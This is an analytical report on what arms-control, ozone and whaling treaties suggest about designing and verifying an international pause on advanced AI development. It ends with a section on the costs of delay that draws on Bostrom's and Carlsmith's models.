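| Iranian enrichment at Natanz, 2002 | An exile group | Confirmed it within months |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Found traces of uranium after Israel bombed the site |

Iraq had imported tens of tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and these purchases were useful evidence in the biological weapons case. Chip sales records could serve the same purpose for AI. The IAEA also reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. Scher thinks this method would carry over easily to AI research, but it would mostly detect work that researchers publish.

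Intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments insisted that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. UN inspectors returned, searched hundreds of sites and found no active programme, but the US invaded. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological stockpile in the early 1990s. Iraq had lied so often that Washington and London did not believe it when it told the truth. Under a treaty that permits attacks on suspected AI projects, a government with a record of deception might be unable to prove that a building was empty.

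### Powers that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks stronger than either of the older treaties, because a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. But Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a secret chemical weapons programme but did not request a challenge inspection. The IAEA has been almost as reluctant to demand special inspections since North Korea refused one in 1993.

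Governments have reasons not to request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. A request may also reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused can respond with a request of its own. The power to request inspections may still deter some cheating, but this becomes less likely the longer it goes unused.

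Inspections work better when neither side has to accuse the other of cheating. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without giving a reason. The two sides made more than 300 between 2011 and 2020. The Covid pandemic then interrupted the visits, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty could give the US and China a similar quota, so that visits to each other's data centres were routine and neither government could veto them. But New START's inspectors went to declared bases, and a quota would help detect covert AI projects only if it also covered undeclared buildings.

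### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bomb needs about as much fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) as it did in 1970. If the amount had fallen threefold a year, like the compute needed for a given AI capability, the IAEA's 25 kg threshold would have dropped below half a gram within ten years. If governments had slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, the threshold would have been just under 1 kg after thirty years, which would be difficult to track but perhaps not impossible. Production of the material did improve, because centrifuges are smaller and use far less electricity than the plants they replaced. Inspectors have struggled even with this much slower change, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

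Commercial demand makes AI harder to control too. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and hardly any business needs it at 90%, so a country that enriches to 60% will struggle to give a commercial reason for it. Chips that serve customers can't be told apart as clearly from chips that train a forbidden model. Companies throughout the economy want as many of these chips as they can get, and they would lobby against inspections far more strongly than the small nuclear industry did.

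AI hardware is in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years, so Iran can wait with whatever it has hidden, whereas hidden AI chips wear out within several years. AI research, however, is more like biological weapons research, because small groups can do it in ordinary buildings and much of the work also has legal uses. Scher expects AI research to be even harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. A halt would therefore have to combine something like the NPT for chips with a better version of the BWC for research.

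The most important difference is how much failure the world can survive. The NPT began by accepting five nuclear powers, and other countries have learned to live with four more because they can deter a government with a few bombs from using them. A treaty against superintelligence would have no such margin for failure if its supporters are right that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. By that standard, the NPT would have failed in 2006, when North Korea tested a bomb after leaving the treaty.

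## The Montreal Protocol and rules that tighten over time

Members of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have repeatedly tightened its rules, while members of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties have found it hard to change theirs at all. An AI pause would need rules that its members can tighten, because a fixed compute cap gets weaker as training methods improve.

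The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases slowly rise to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them down and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Every country has since joined the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs it, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

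### Adjustments and amendments

Members can change the treaty by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment can add new chemicals or institutions, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and it binds every member, including any that voted against it. A country that objects can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty. According to the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments.

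Members must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the United States and Western Europe a lot of weight. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other members. In practice, members have always adopted adjustments by consensus, though governments may compromise more readily when they know others could outvote them.

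Some of the most important adjustments moved a deadline several years earlier. The HCFCs in the table are hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products and damage ozone less.

| Adjustment | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Developed countries halve CFCs by the late 1990s | They end them by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries end CFCs by 2000 | They end them by 1996 |
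| Montreal, 1997 | Developed countries end methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010 | They end it by 2005 |
| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries end HCFCs by 2040 | They end nearly all use by 2030 |

Some changes were smaller. In 1995, members lowered one figure in the HCFC limit from 3.1% to 2.8% (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). Most of the 1995 changes took effect eight months after members adopted them, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

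Amendments take much longer. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes for CFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 164 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment almost nine years later, which left more than thirty outside it.

Under an AI treaty with the same two procedures, lowering the compute cap would be an adjustment, while extending the treaty to new activities, such as using existing models for AI research, would probably need an amendment. Even an eight-month wait for a lower cap to apply could matter. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in that time. If governments have cut research to a tenth of its former level, the compute needed falls by only about 7%.

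An adjustment also needs to take effect in domestic law. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule whenever the treaty's schedule becomes stricter, so Congress doesn't have to vote each time. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that a different kind of decision by the treaty's members, on exemptions for methyl bromide, was not binding American law. An AI law would need a requirement like the one in the Clean Air Act, or every lower cap could be held up in Congress.

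### What kept countries in

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them a few years later. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and air conditioners that contained the chemicals. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to non-members. South Korea, which had a growing industry in such products, joined in 1992, partly for this reason. Non-members could keep trading with members if they proved they were following the rules.

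Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could also delay each cut by ten years, and had to end CFC use by 2010 instead of 1996. India and China had been reluctant to accept limits on a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. They joined after the London meeting of 1990, which created the Multilateral Fund.

The fund pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Richer countries have pledged more than $5 billion to it since 1991, or roughly $150 million a year. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years. It also pays for small ozone offices in more than 140 governments, so even when ministers lose interest, someone in each government still has the job of carrying out the treaty. More recently, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), it has approved first-stage plans to reduce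 HFCs in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or less than $2 million per country.

The fund may now be losing support. In November 2026 members approved $695 million for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and $335 million of the new sum was unspent money carried over. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel had estimated the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the approved sum covers 41% to 57% of the estimate. The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates disagreed.

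Scientific and technical panels review the treaty at least every four years. One panel studies the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes. Many members of the third panel have worked in the industries that use the chemicals. They have an obvious conflict of interest, but they know whether a new refrigerant works. Their reports gave governments evidence that industry could phase out the chemicals faster than the schedule required.

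A country that falls behind on its commitments gets help first. It can report itself to a committee of ten member countries, which works out a plan with it and can recommend money or technical advice. If that fails, the treaty's members can issue a warning and eventually suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals as a member. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline, which it would have had little reason to do if the only response were punishment. Members restricted its exports, donors helped pay to close its factories, and production of the chemicals ended in 2000.

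### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

The treaty's hardest test involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, except for a few exempted uses. In May 2018 a team led by the American government scientist Stephen Montzka reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012.

The team could tell this without visiting a factory, because emissions follow from the amount of the gas in the atmosphere:

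emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount / average lifetime

CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the air, so with no emissions the amount there would fall by roughly 2% a year. Before 2012 it fell by a little under 1% a year, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking. Then the decline slowed by about half. Leaks from old products should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making the gas again.

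The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. Researchers then examined readings from two stations that measure the air many times a day, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. The readings rose sharply when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019, an international team combined them with weather models and estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody located the rest, partly because stations cover so little of the world.

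The stations could trace the emissions to provinces but not to individual factories. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials then inspected many more companies and closed some illegal plants.

Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Axios' *UN report* (2023) stated that the decline had put the ozone layer back on course to recover within four decades.

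Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably explain much of this, but perhaps not all. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had started to fall one or two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. The cheating had also gone on for about five years before anyone reported it. The ozone layer can survive a delay that long, but a covert project under an AI pause might finish in less time.

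China's government also had little reason to protect companies that were saving some money on foam. If the government had run the factories itself, publicity might not have stopped them.

### An unfinished recovery

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

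The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The hole was small in 2025, but unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. The American agency NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at the peak they reached in 2000.

The Montreal Protocol still lets chemical companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these uses and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. The exemption is part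 of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would take an amendment. MIRI's draft exempts self-driving cars and medical technology, and over thirty years an exemption like this could let through more restricted AI development than anyone expected at the start.

Monitoring is also getting weaker. WMO warned in September 2026 that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, treaty members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability. Members also could not agree on new measures against illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, still don't match what countries report, and members responded by encouraging governments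 to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### What an AI treaty could copy

The protocol's most useful feature may be that its limits tighten by default. The 1987 text set the first cuts years in advance, and the 50% cut would apply unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the US or China can block a lower cap. If the treaty instead scheduled cuts to the cap from the start, the same veto would let each government stop the other from relaxing them.

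If research fell to a tenth of its former level, the cap would have to fall by about 36% every four years to keep up with progress that had been threefold a year before the cut, or by about half if it had been sixfold. MIRI's technical body could measure the actual rate, as the ozone panels do for substitutes, and propose corrections. A sudden discovery would still require a faster decision. Either government could also keep the cap falling after the reason for it had gone.

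A two-thirds vote would be harder to copy, because the US and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them. Adapting the ozone treaty's old consumption test to shares of computing power might not help, because it would probably give the US a veto but not China.

Trade measures should work at least as well for AI as they did for CFCs. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. But a country can copy an algorithm without importing anything, so trade measures would do little to restrict research.

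Funding would do less to secure compliance with an AI pause than it did under the Montreal Protocol. The Multilateral Fund could pay for new refrigerators because the replacements worked about as well. Technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI in 2026, and no product that would be legal under a pause offers what people hope to gain from superintelligence. A fund could pay for inspectors and monitoring equipment in poorer countries, and for offices like the ozone offices, but it could not compensate a government that believed it was giving up dominance over its rivals.

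The lack of a substitute for AI also affects how easily governments can tighten the rules. Each cut in CFCs increased demand for alternatives, which became cheaper and made the next cut easier. Each lower threshold for AI would affect more people, and the benefits they gave up would probably grow. Governments could therefore find each adjustment harder than the one before, even with the same voting procedure.

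AI training releases nothing into the air that a station in another country could sample. The nearest equivalent is to compare the number of chips made with the number inspectors can find. A growing difference would be a warning, as the slower fall in CFC-11 was, without anyone having to accuse a particular country. But nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already brought into China, so the count would start with a large error. It would also miss improvements in algorithms.

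Offering help before punishment would suit a university that exceeded the limit by accident, or a poor country that couldn't keep proper records of its chips. But a government deliberately building superintelligence would not report itself, and a plan to bring it back into compliance over several years would give it time to finish. A ten-year grace period would be even worse, since companies that wanted to continue would move to a country that had one. Poorer countries could still get extra time to register small clusters, as long as the training cap applied to them from the first day.

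## The whaling moratorium: a temporary ban that stayed

The ban on commercial whaling began as a pause to give scientists time to work out safe catch limits. They had a method by 1994, but governments never lifted the ban, and it was still in force in December 2026.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits under a 1946 convention that aims to conserve whales and so keep the whaling industry going. The commission was slow to achieve either aim, and whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s and about 2.9 million over the twentieth century, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). By the early 1980s the commission was setting limits with a formula that needed better data than its scientists had, so members kept arguing over the numbers.

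### What members agreed in 1982

In July 1982 members voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. Their Scientific Committee had not advised a ban on hunting all species. Some governments supported the ban because they wanted to pause whaling until the science improved, and others because they thought whaling was wrong.

The new paragraph, reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, required the limits to be "kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission would assess the ban's effect on whale stocks and "consider modification". The text did not specify what finding would end the ban, and the limits would stay at zero after 1990 unless three-quarters of those voting chose another number. If all 89 current members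 voted, 23 could keep the ban in place.

### The method scientists produced

The Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that sets catch limits using only records of past catches and survey estimates of current numbers. It allows no hunting of a stock that seems to have fallen below 54% of its original size. If nobody surveys the whales for eight years, the limit starts shrinking towards zero. The scientists tested the formula on hundred-year simulations of whale populations that included errors such as records that understated past catches.

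The committee recommended the procedure unanimously, but the commission did not adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted it on 27 May 1994. The day before, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994), members had created a sanctuary around Antarctica, which closed the richest whaling grounds regardless of what catches the procedure might allow.

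Members also decided not to use the formula until they had agreed on inspections. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) listed an effective inspection and observation scheme among the steps still to be completed. Negotiators worked on the scheme for twelve years. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes disputes over how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who would pay.

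In 2004 the commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise. Whaling countries would accept observers and DNA registers, and the ban would expire on a fixed date. For about the first five years, they would be allowed to hunt only in their own waters. Some governments thought this a good basis for further work, but others rejected it. The next year Japan proposed its own version, which lost by 29 votes to 23. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse, and the commission planned no further work on the scheme.

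### Did opponents move the goal?

Whaling countries say that opponents of whaling changed the conditions for lifting the ban. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling apart from limited hunting by Indigenous communities, a position that no inspection scheme could have changed. Some governments objected to Fischer's plan partly because it tied the end of the ban to the completion of the inspection scheme, and they would not promise to lift the ban even if they got the inspections they wanted. Opponents also asked for more animal welfare measures and an end to scientific whaling, neither of which was in the 1982 text.

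But there were also good reasons to demand inspections, because a formula for safe catches is of little use if fleets can hide what they kill. From late 1993, former Soviet scientists revealed that between 1948 and 1979 their country's fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The cheating in the Antarctic largely stopped after foreign observers went aboard in 1972. A document published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes widespread doubts, based on this kind of history, that anyone could regulate commercial whaling effectively.

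Each explanation is probably right about some governments. As long as the scheme was unfinished, countries that wanted stricter inspections and countries that wanted no whaling at all could vote the same way. Nobody can tell how many countries would have lifted the ban if the inspections had been good enough, because their governments never had to decide.

### Legal ways round the ban

Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the ban. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has never withdrawn it, although it no longer hunts whales commercially. Norway stopped commercial hunting after 1987 but resumed in 1993. It sets its own catch limits, which campaigners say are higher than the commission's formula would allow. The Environmental Investigation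 Agency, a campaign group, says Norway stopped requiring electronic monitors on whaling boats in 2023.

Iceland did not object in 1982, so the ban applied to it. It left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the ban. Members let it back in by a margin of one vote. Iceland had promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and to keep holding off after that as long as talks on inspections were making progress. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

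Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened to exclude Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, as Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* recounts. But the whaling convention lets each government issue permits to kill as many whales for research as it chooses. Japan began issuing them in 1987, as it was giving up commercial whaling. The convention requires the whalers to use the carcasses, so Japan could legally sell the meat. It had killed 17,637 whales this way by 2019. The US meanwhile closed its waters to nearly all foreign fishing boats, so it could not make the same threat again.

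Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. In 2014 the court ruled that the aims of Japan's Antarctic research did not justify killing so many whales, and ordered Japan to stop the programme. Japan obeyed and caught no whales there the following season. It then designed a new programme that took 335 whales in 2015–16, more than the old one took in either of its last two seasons. Japan also changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, so that other countries could no longer sue it there over whaling.

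In September 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow some commercial whaling again and to make its rules easier to change. Members voted the plan down by 41 to 27. That December, Japan announced that it was leaving, and in July 2019 it began commercial hunting in its own waters.

### What happened to the catch

The table uses figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which end in 2022. It includes commercial and scientific whaling but not subsistence hunting by Indigenous communities.

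| Year | Japan | Norway | Iceland | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 (first season of the ban) | 2,769 | 379 | 116 | 3,097 | 6,361 |
| 1991 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 270 | 581 | 148 | 0 | 999 |

The ban worked best about five years in, when the Soviet Union had stopped whaling and Norway had paused. Catches then grew more than sixfold by 2005 as whaling countries made more use of the exceptions. Even so, the ban has held down the total. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, fewer than whalers killed in a single year in the 1960s.

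The ban only partly explains the decline in whaling. Most of the fall in catches came before 1986, because whales had become scarce and the commission had already protected species such as the blue whale. Demand was also shrinking. Cheaper substitutes had replaced whale oil, and few people still eat whale meat.

Japan's catch fell by more than half after it left the International Whaling Commission, because it stopped hunting in the Antarctic. It may also have had less reason to hunt so much once it no longer needed to defend its rights inside the commission. But it has since added fin whales, a larger species, to its hunt.

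### The position in 2026

The commission met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that could have led back to commercial whaling. It called for a task force to consider reviving the formula for catch limits, according to OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reported that supporters withdrew the resolution on the last day. Similar proposals had failed in 2022 and 2024.

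Opponents of whaling have trouble changing the rules too. At the same meeting, they failed yet again to create a South Atlantic sanctuary, which also needs a three-quarters majority.

Iceland may soon stop whaling voluntarily. Its government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026). The head of the last active whaling company told Reuters that earlier bills had all failed. The company was allowed to kill up to 150 fin whales in 2026 and had killed 80 by September, according to campaigners' figures in Williams (2026), *Iceland towards ban on whaling*.

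### Exit conditions for an AI pause

The whaling scientists answered the question the commission had asked them, but many members cared more about whether people should kill whales at all. An AI pause would probably have a similar mix of supporters. Some would want it only until researchers solved alignment, while others would fear for their jobs or object to superintelligence in principle. If researchers announced a solution, the second group could argue for keeping the pause because controls on misuse were not ready, and they might be right. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting its proposed halt include both alignment and such controls, so a delay in either could prolong the halt.

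A treaty could make this less likely by naming in advance who decides whether each condition has been met and what evidence would be enough. It could also keep the permanent and temporary parts separate, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, so that people who oppose superintelligence on principle have to make that case openly. But no wording can make a government accept a technology it considers wrong or too dangerous.

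The countries that decide whether to lift a ban may also change. The whaling commission had 14 members in 1972, and any country can join, including one that has never hunted whales. Both sides of the whaling dispute encouraged friendly governments to join. Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner has put Japanese aid to his country at more than $200 million over two decades, and asked whether there was anything wrong with that. In 2006 members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the ban was no longer necessary, and in 2018 they declared by 40 to 27 that it was still important. Neither vote was based on a discovery about whales or could change the catch limits.

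MIRI's two-member Council would be much harder to pack, since both members must agree to admit a third. But either government could change its mind after an election or a change of leader, and both would have an enormous stake in the questions they were judging. A panel of scientists would be more independent, though governments would still choose the scientists. Hammond's resignation shows that even a unanimous panel can do little if governments ignore it.

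If the limits lapsed unless members renewed them, opponents of whaling could not keep a ban by refusing to agree on the final details. That might have been a reasonable rule for whaling, since members could have restored the ban if stocks started to fall. Lifting limits on superintelligence too early might be irreversible, so there is a much stronger case for keeping them until governments agree to end them. But governments eager to resume development may then come to believe that agreement is impossible. Japan stayed in the commission for three decades after it stopped commercial whaling, and left soon after members rejected its last compromise. Other countries have left arms treaties to build weapons, but Japan mainly wanted to resume commercial whaling, which the convention had been written to allow.

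Research exemptions need particular care in an AI treaty, because safety researchers would have good reasons to ask for them. Japan could decide for itself what counted as research, and 27 years passed before a court ordered it to stop one programme. MIRI's draft handles exemptions better, because an international body grants them and either Council member can object. A government that wanted to keep training large models could still call the work alignment research, and inspectors would have to judge whether the project needed so much compute.

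AI companies would also press much harder for exceptions than whalers did. The whaling ban survived forty years partly because so few people still wanted to hunt whales. Iceland, for example, has only one active commercial whaling company left.

The commission could also let three countries continue whaling because most species can withstand the losses. The three killed 999 whales in 2022, less than 2% of the yearly catch in the 1960s. If MIRI is right about the danger, an AI pause could not safely allow even one country to opt out by objecting, as Norway did.

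## The costs of waiting and the power of the enforcers

The downsides of an extended pause on AI would grow every year, unlike those of the whaling ban. People would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and officials would have to monitor computers and researchers for decades, using powers that a later government could abuse.

### Lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a safe superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

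He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If it also had a probability x of killing everyone at once, building it would lengthen the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

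which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Governments could wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year during the wait, and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another year of delay benefits people now alive only if the reduction in risk outweighs the harm to them from that year's deaths.

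Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by five percentage points, to 45%. The 2.5% of people who die that year lose a 50% chance of a very long life, which lowers the group's average chance by 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After nine years the risk is about 19%. Another year of waiting would cut it by a little under two points, but deaths that year would lower the average chance by about two, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Bostrom's formula gives 9.4 years as the best time to build.

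Waiting thirty years or more makes sense in this version of the model only if the initial risk is at least 94% and falls by no more than about 2% a year. If the risk falls faster, researchers finish sooner, and if it falls much more slowly, most people now alive would die before they benefited from the wait.

The results depend on how people value the future. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the basic model favours building at once. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who discount future years of life by 3% annually should instead wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less and the danger of dying soon counts for more. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the model would again favour building at once.

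Bostrom would put any pause near the end of development. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system, so he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully. MIRI's halt would rule this out because it would begin before such a system existed. But Bostrom's plan requires that somebody can still stop when a superintelligence is nearly finished and rivals are close behind.

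In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is fair for much of the paper, though Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Counting future generations

Carlsmith accepts the basic logic but thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. The right rate for a thirty-year pause is probably between the two. At Bostrom's rate, 53% of the people now alive would be dead after thirty years, which looks too high because about half of them are under 31. The figure falls to 20% at a rate of 0.75%, but that is too low because death rates rise as people age.

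Carlsmith's larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Ignoring future people, Carlsmith writes, would be "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom chose this perspective deliberately and left one that counts future people for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the perspective he chose was the correct one.

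For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year. On that estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for years, but perhaps not for decades.

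The table shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence, using the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Years of waiting | Remaining risk from AI | A person now alive, 2.5% annual death rate | A person now alive, 0.75% annual death rate | Humanity, 0.1% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 64% | 77% | 82% |
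| 20 | 6% | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 30 | 2% | 46% | 78% | 95% |

At Bostrom's death rate, people now alive would do slightly worse by waiting thirty years than by building at once, even though building at once carries a 50% chance of disaster. At Carlsmith's rate, these people would do best to wait about twenty years. Humanity as a whole would do best to wait about 38 years, if a safe superintelligence removed all other dangers.

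That last figure depends heavily on how dangerous the world is during the pause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay reduces the total risk if AI is much more dangerous than everything else, and tends to increase it if the other dangers are greater. If existing AI made biological weapons easier to build and the background risk rose to 1% a year, the best delay would fall from 38 years to about 17.

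It also depends on steady progress in alignment. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, thirty years of waiting would reduce it from 50% to 37%. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, it would then be best for people alive today to build immediately, but best for humanity as a whole to wait about 170 years. The interests of living and future people conflict most sharply when alignment is slow and difficult, as MIRI expects it to be.

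However, counting future people does not justify waiting for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. Selfish people should accept larger risks, so better safety methods might persuade some of them to build sooner.

### Lost growth and lost investors

A pause would lead to lower incomes as well as lost lives. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later technologies. If, for illustration, a pause cut annual economic growth from 3% to 2%, incomes would be about 5% lower than otherwise after five years and 25% lower after thirty.

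MIRI's draft would block more capable AI but leave existing AI in use. Businesses would still have years of work adapting to the models they already had. It is much less clear how long the gains from that work would last, and few of them would make up for not having a cure for ageing.

Researchers could also keep looking for other ways to get what people want from superintelligence. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medical AI, and Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in ordinary medicine could justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if doctors could cut age-related deaths by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. Carlsmith mentions AI tools that are narrow or have little ability to act on their own, though he suspects they would provide fewer of superintelligence's benefits than their supporters hope.

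Carlsmith also discusses whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer. The copies could work on alignment much faster than people can. He thinks the technology is still quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large effort could make a big difference. Emulation would need a lot of computing power, which the rules of the pause would have to allow.

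A pause might also destroy the investment that AI depends on. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that short-term progress comes mainly from growing investment, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding after which investors would be hard to win back. AI would then advance only through gradual improvements in chips, which MIRI would also restrict. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

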